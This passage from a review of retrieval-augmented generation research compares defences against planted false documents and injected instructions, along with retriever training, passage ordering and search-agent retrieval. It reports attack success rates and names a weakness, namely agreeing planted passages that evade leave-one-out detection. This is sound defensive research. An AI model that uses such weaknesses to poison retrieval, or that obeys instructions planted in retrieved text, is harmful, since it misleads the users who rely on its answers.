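Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. Unlike RetRobust, RAAT and ATM, none of these fine-tunes the generator. The table again averages results over the seven attacks on NQ, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

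| Defence | Method | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 14% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 79% | 12% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds improbable | 78% | 14% |
| Norm filter | Removes text whose vector has an unusual length | 78% | 14% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares the documents with the model's own knowledge | 52% | 40% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the documents lead to an answer | 50% | 45% |
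| RobustRAG | Processes the documents separately and combines the results | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious documents and consults the model's own knowledge | 4% | 71% |

Both simple filters failed completely. Fluent false passages are no more improbable than true ones, so a perplexity filter has nothing to detect.

InstructRAG was much better against some attacks than others, so a defence's success against one kind of planted text is a poor guide to its success against another. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 96 to 39 per cent, but that of false evidence only from 71 to 54 per cent. For three other attacks, which try to make the system refuse to answer, it cut the average success rate from 77 to 2 per cent.

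Zhang and colleagues conclude from all 15 of their question sets that even defences like TrustRAG only partly reduce the harm, although TrustRAG's result looks close to a solution. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that TrustRAG and AstuteRAG work less well on facts the model doesn't know, because they depend on what it already knows. NQ may hide this weakness, since GPT-4o-mini probably knows many of the answers. It would know less about a company's private files or last week's news.

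PRA-RAG looks for agreement among the documents instead. It forms every possible group of n documents from the K retrieved, turns each group into a vector, and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors. The system then answers from the group at the centre. If ε documents are planted, the method relies on most of the groups being free of them:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

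Ten documents form 45 possible groups of two. Two planted documents leave 28 clean groups, a majority, but three leave only 21. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, Tan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1 per cent and an accuracy of 71 per cent when 20 per cent of the retrieved texts were planted.

The mathematical guarantee limits how far planted text can move the selected vector. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and it fails once the attacker supplies too many of the documents, as in the HotpotQA attacks above. That threshold doesn't depend on the generator, so a stronger model would not raise it.

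### Training the retriever against planted text

Developers can also train the retriever to rank planted passages lower, so that fewer of them reach the generator. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, did this in a defence system that shares its name with the fact-checking benchmark but is unrelated to it. (A document filter from 2025 is called RAGuard as well.)

They had a language model rewrite golden passages in one of three ways: by adding false statements, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. For the Olympic question, a reversed passage might say that Coubertin did not found the committee. The retriever then trains on sets of a question q, its golden passage d⁺ and a worse passage d⁻. In 30 per cent of the sets, the worse passage is the golden passage's own false rewrite. In the others, it is an ordinary passage chosen at random. With s for the similarity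 between question and passage, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; s(q, d^-) - s(q, d^+) + 0.2\big)$$

If the golden passage has a similarity of 0.70 and the false one 0.65, the loss is 0.15. Training widens the gap until the golden passage's similarity is at least 0.2 higher, which brings the loss to zero.

This is adversarial training in a weaker sense than ATM's, because Kumar and colleagues wrote the false passages once, before training began, and did not search for new ones that would fool the improved retriever.

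An attack counted as successful if the false passage ranked above the golden one and misled the generator, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on NQ without any other defence. Recall is the share of questions whose golden passage ranked in the top five.

| Retriever | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Recall, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
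| Training on false rewrites | 9.1% | 7.2% | 31.9% |

Training reduced attack success at 10 per cent poisoning and raised it at 5 per cent. Neither change is reliable, because each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that an attack could affect, and Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once. The figures for 5 per cent poisoning are consistent with two successes out of 33 before training and three after. At 10 per cent, the improvement amounts to six questions at most.

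The rise in recall is larger, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages go with its training questions. They don't claim that the training would work on other subjects, and on a medical collection, attack success was about the same with and without it.

The attacks were also weak. They succeeded between 2.9 and 10.1 per cent of the time against the ordinary retriever, compared with an average of 78 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' main test on NQ. Kumar and colleagues' false passages were plain rewrites that nobody had optimised to rank highly, and each question had at most one among its retrieved passages. A more determined attacker might succeed despite this training.

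Most of the system's protection came from a second component, which works when the model answers. It generates an answer from all five passages, then five more, each leaving out a different passage. A passage is suspect if removing it changes the answer sharply or makes the model more certain, and the system discards the most suspect one. No attack succeeded in any condition where Kumar and colleagues tested this component, but it must run the generator six times per question before the final answer.

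The same method would probably fail if several planted passages agreed. Suppose two passages name Brookes as the founder and the model gives that answer. Removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues call this the main known weakness. Removing suspicious passages one after another might help, but they have not yet measured how well that works.

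### Adversarial training and model size

The gains in RAG shrink with model size, but research on language models in general suggests a different pattern for adversarial training. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, found that larger models responded substantially better to adversarial training, though greater size brought little or no benefit without such a defence.

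In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) studied models that differed in size by up to about a thousandfold, on several classification tasks and under several attacks. Models without explicit safety training again did not become consistently more robust with size. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because the extra computation per example outweighed the saving.

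Howe and colleagues also measured how much more computation an attacker needs as the defender uses more for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, the computation the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's. As an illustration, if the attacker's required computation grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used four times as much would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The balance shifted towards the defender in larger models, so defence might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued.

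These results are compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding because the two groups measured different things. Howe and colleagues compared models' performance under attack before and after adversarial training, while Ding and colleagues compared elaborate training with simple training, mostly on ordinary search results. A large model could gain a great deal from adversarial training when under attack and nothing on an ordinary search. Classification also differs from RAG because a classifier should give the same answer despite the attacker's changes, whereas a RAG model should change its answer when a document contains a genuine correction.

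That difficulty is smaller for planted instructions, because a model rarely has a good reason to obey a retrieved document. Adversarial training is therefore a more natural remedy for instructions than for false evidence. In the GPT-Red experiments described earlier, defenders became more robust by training against an attacker that was also learning, which suggests that the quality of the attacks in training matters too. The experiments didn't test whether a larger defender needs less of this training.

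### Why the finding doesn't yet extend to attacks

The best explanation for the shrinking gains is that newer models already have most of the skills that robust training teaches. That explanation is much weaker for attacks, because models that handled ordinary search results well still gave the attacker's answer to most questions, which left plenty of room for improvement. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that counterfactual noise still harmed Llama-2-70B.

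Elaborate training may not help even where a model has room to improve. ATM helped a 7B model most when half of its documents were fabricated, but there is no comparable result for a much larger model. When every document in the prompt is false, the generator may have no way to tell, so the fix has to come from the retriever, the filter or the collection.

To settle the question, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model with both simple and elaborate methods, then let an attacker adapt to each trained model. A fixed set of false documents would not be enough, because a model can learn to resist those documents and still be misled by new ones. Researchers should report both the attack success rate and accuracy on honest documents that contradict the model's memory, so that a model can't score well by ignoring everything it retrieves.

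Until then, dropping the document filter would be a mistake for a collection that strangers can edit, since the best filtering system in Zhang and colleagues' tests gave far more protection than a more capable model did. In the first version of their paper, Ding and colleagues suggest that developers using powerful models could replace elaborate document filtering with simpler retrieval, but they acknowledge in their ethics statement that adversarial training doesn't remove the risk from sources that contain misinformation.

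## Does careful document choice at answer time still pay with strong models?

Strong models still answer much better with better documents, but the most elaborate ways of choosing those documents often add little. Ding and colleagues didn't test their suggestion about simpler retrieval, because they varied only the training documents and always gave the trained model the top five search results. Even if two training recipes both scored, say, 35 with those five passages, both might score 50 with better ones.

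### From search results to prompt

After training, a developer still has to decide how many passages to put in the prompt and in what order, and whether to rerank or filter them first.

A reranker is slower than a retriever because it processes the question together with each passage instead of comparing precomputed vectors, so it usually handles only the top few dozen results. The reranker monoT5, for example, outputs "true" or "false" for a passage's relevance, and the probability of "true" is the passage's score.

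In the Olympic example, the passage about Coubertin ranked third. A system that uses only the top two results would miss it unless a reranker moved it up. A filter removes passages, so the model cannot use evidence that the filter wrongly discards, as happened in Yoran and colleagues' experiment.

### More passages help, then hurt

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested how many passages models can use. They gave NQ questions to Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with passages from either BM25 or e5, a neural retriever. With e5, every model's accuracy rose at first as they added passages, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

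The cause appears to be hard negatives, which are on-topic passages that lack the answer. When Jin and colleagues combined one passage that contained the answer with a growing number that didn't, passages retrieved by e5 did the most harm and random ones the least. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not hard negatives. For a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, the wrong passages from e5 were all about Nigeria, mostly its climate, while those from BM25 included passages about the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom.

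Gemma-2-9B was still more accurate with the better retriever, e5. Its accuracy was roughly 47 to 54 per cent with e5, depending on the number of passages, and never much above 44 per cent with BM25.

Jin and colleagues' simplest remedy is to reorder the passages. Models tend to make better use of text at the beginning and end of a prompt, so the best passages go there. If d₁ is the highest-ranked of k passages, the position of passage dᵢ is

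$$\text{position}(d_i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd} \\[2ex] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

Reordering puts the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end, so five passages would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This made almost no difference with a few passages but consistently helped with many. The gain can be small, since with the e5 retriever and up to 40 passages, Gemma-2-9B's NQ scores were all within about 3 points of one another, whether or not the passages were reordered.

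The other remedy is fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples with retrieved passages, then tested them on nine new question sets. The trained models beat the ordinary chat versions on all nine, and their accuracy usually held up better as the number of passages grew. Training them to explain which passages were relevant before answering raised scores further. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, but the steadier accuracy suggests that training also makes the number of passages less critical.

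Distracting passages do more harm than extra text alone. The Decoder reports that researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem removed distracting documents from a set of 20 and lengthened the rest to keep the total length constant. This improved results by up to 10 per cent for most models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but Qwen2 did about as well with all 20.

### Simple systems against multi-stage ones

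*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compares simple retrieval with two multi-stage systems for answering questions about long documents. RAPTOR groups related passages, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats this to build a searchable tree of summaries. ReadAgent divides a document into pages, summarises each one and lets the model choose which pages to reread.

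DOS RAG, a simple system, retrieves the passages most similar to the question and restores their original order in the document. A plain version leaves them in order of similarity. The table shows accuracy on ∞Bench, which has 229 multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens. The columns give the maximum number of retrieved tokens.

| Model | System | 1,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
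|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | RAPTOR | 65.6 | 71.6 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain retrieval | 69.9 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DOS RAG | 68.9 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | RAPTOR | 73.8 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | Plain retrieval | 76.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | DOS RAG | 75.6 | 85.9 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

RAPTOR scored below plain retrieval at every budget with both models, so it had no advantage to lose with the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote RAPTOR's summaries even when GPT-4o answered the questions, which may have lowered GPT-4o's scores.

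ReadAgent used an average of 86,000 tokens per question, more than twice the largest budget in the table. It scored 76.2 with GPT-4o-mini and 90.3 with GPT-4o, respectively 7.9 and 2.8 points below DOS RAG's best scores. This elaborate system did relatively better with the stronger model, the opposite of what one might expect from Ding and colleagues' finding.

The stronger model also benefited from more text. GPT-4o-mini did best with 10,000 tokens and GPT-4o with 30,000, but both scored lower with 40,000. On QuALITY, a set of questions about much shorter documents, GPT-4o did best with the whole document.

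Every passage in these tests came from the one document that the question was about, so the models didn't face misleading text from other sources, which is part of the usual RAG problem. Restoring the passages' original order also makes less sense when they come from unrelated documents.

### Searching a larger collection

A developer can also improve search results by adding documents to the collection. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and added them to the searchable collection one part at a time. Five Qwen3 models answered questions using the top eight chunks of text from each search. The table shows EM with one part and with all 12.

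| Model | NQ, 1 part | NQ, 12 parts | NQ gain | TriviaQA gain | WebQuestions gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.7 | 25.1 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.7B | 23.7 | 31.3 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| 4B | 28.5 | 34.9 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 8B | 30.2 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| 14B | 32.5 | 37.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 1.5 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models tend to gain the most, but the smallest models gained the most EM points. They base their conclusion partly on how easily each model caught up with the next larger one. On NQ, the 4B model needed twice as many documents to match the 8B model's starting score, while the 0.6B model needed six times as many to match the 1.7B model's. But the 4B model had only 1.8 points to make up, compared with 7.1 for the 0.6B model.

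Mid-sized models also made the best use of retrieved answers on questions they could not answer alone. This comparison puts larger models at a disadvantage because they can answer more of the easy questions alone, so their remaining questions are harder.

Most of the benefit came from the first few parts of the collection. With four parts, the 14B model gained 4.6 of its eventual 5.2 points on NQ. The larger collection helped mainly because the prompt more often included a passage with the answer, and the models did not get better at using such passages.

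### Search agents and their retrievers

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that lets researchers change an agent's retriever while keeping everything else the same. The test has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, including human-checked evidence.

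GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions with BM25 and 70.1 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a neural retriever. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6 to 35.4 per cent. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence directly, it answered 93.5 per cent, so most of its failures came from not finding the right documents.

When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the neural retriever fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent. The original collection already held the evidence for every question, so the new documents mostly competed with that evidence for retrieval.

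BM25's poor results turned out to be largely a matter of settings. For each query word w, BM25 adds to a document's score

$$\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

where IDF(w) is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the word appears, ℓ is the document's length and ℓ̄ the average length. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls the penalty for length.

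Suppose a document of average length uses a word twice, and one ten times as long uses it ten times. With the default settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, BM25's term-frequency factor is 1.31 for the short document and 1.34 for the long one, so the long document scores slightly higher even though the word is half as frequent in it. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, the factors are 1.83 and 1.00, so the short document scores higher.

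Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found that this change raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, from 25.9 to 50.6 per cent. The model scored 42.1 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B. They chose the settings using the test questions, which favours BM25, but a wide range of values for k₁ worked well. Keyword search also suits the queries that agents write, such as gpt-oss-20b's `"90+7" attendance 61700`.

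Reranking helped even after a good search. When Meng and colleagues split the documents into passages, gpt-oss-20b scored 57.2 with BM25 alone. Reranking the top 10 results with monoT5 raised the score to 63.1, and reranking the top 50 raised it to 68.9. GPT-5 scored close to that, 70.1, with the neural retriever. A reranker that writes out its reasoning gave gpt-oss-20b about the same result, 68.7.

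*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested stronger models with well-configured BM25. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1 per cent of the questions correctly. On a sample of 100 questions, adjusting BM25's settings raised GPT-5.4's score from 64 to 82 per cent, so better search results still made a large difference to a 2026 model. GPT-5 scored 74.6 per cent, slightly above the 73.0 per cent that the paper's judge gave the earlier system with the neural retriever. Pi-Serini's agent could also browse further down the results and open whole documents, so BM25's settings don't explain all of that improvement.

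The agent did not read all the evidence it found. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of evidence documents that appeared in GPT-5.4's results rose from 70.5 to 95.8 per cent, but the share whose text the agent saw never exceeded 74.7 per cent. With so many results, the agent does much of the document selection itself.

Agents also differ greatly in how well they search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that agents with the same retriever differed by 26 points in the share of golden documents they found, because they wrote different queries. Searching more does not reliably make up for worse queries. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test about Korean topics, raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 changed accuracy by −1 per cent for one model and +4 per cent for another.

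### When simple search is enough

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models can rely on a simpler retriever. The simple system lets the agent combine keywords with AND, OR and NOT. The hybrid system combines BM25 with a neural retriever and took 41 times as long to prepare for a Wikipedia-sized collection.

On that collection, the hybrid system led by about three points with Qwen3.5-4B. With the much stronger Qwen3.5-Plus, the two systems were level there, but the hybrid still led by 2.3 points on smaller collections.

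Keyword search also did better when Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages. The agent gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3 per cent of questions with keyword search and 12.8 per cent with the hybrid. A failed keyword search may make it clearer that the evidence is missing, whereas the hybrid can still return passages that are on topic but don't support an answer.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that exact-text search generally beat vector search over conversation histories. The scores depended strongly on the software that ran the agent, so a result from one system may not hold in another.

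### Gains by model strength

The table compares a weaker and a stronger model for each choice, with gains in points. The gains for passage order are averages over all the text budgets that Laitenberger and colleagues tested.

| Choice at answer time | Weaker model | Gain | Stronger model | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage order, ∞Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 4.6 | GPT-4o | 3.6 | Laitenberger and colleagues |
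| Original passage order, QuALITY | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | GPT-4o | 3.0 | Laitenberger and colleagues |
| 12 times as many documents, NQ | Qwen3-0.6B | 8.4 | Qwen3-14B | 5.2 | Ning and colleagues |
| Neural retriever instead of default BM25 | gpt-oss-20b | 13.5 | gpt-oss-120b | 14.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Neural retriever instead of default BM25 | GPT-4.1 | 20.8 | GPT-5 | 14.2 | Chen and colleagues |
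| Better BM25 settings | gpt-oss-20b | 24.7 | GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | Meng and colleagues; Hsu and colleagues |
| Hybrid instead of keyword search, large collection | Qwen3.5-4B | about 3 | Qwen3.5-Plus | −0.1 | Zeng and colleagues |

The stronger model gained less in five of the seven comparisons. Its gain disappeared only with the hybrid retriever, and in the other six comparisons it gained between 3 and 18 points. By contrast, the best and worst training recipes for Qwen2.5-72B differed by about one point. The tests use different questions and scores, and the BM25 comparison also uses different agent software, so the table can't give a precise rate of decline.

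Some of the decline in gains reflects higher starting scores. Better BM25 settings raised GPT-5.4's score less than gpt-oss-20b's, but eliminated half of GPT-5.4's errors and only a third of gpt-oss-20b's.

The hybrid retriever comparison is the closest parallel to Ding and colleagues' finding because it tests an elaborate method against a simple one that already works well. Most of the other comparisons measure the benefit of putting better evidence in the prompt. Newer models may already have the skills that robust training teaches, but they still can't use evidence that the search fails to find. Developers with a strong model therefore have good reason to try a simple, well-configured search before adding more stages, though the search results still need to be good.
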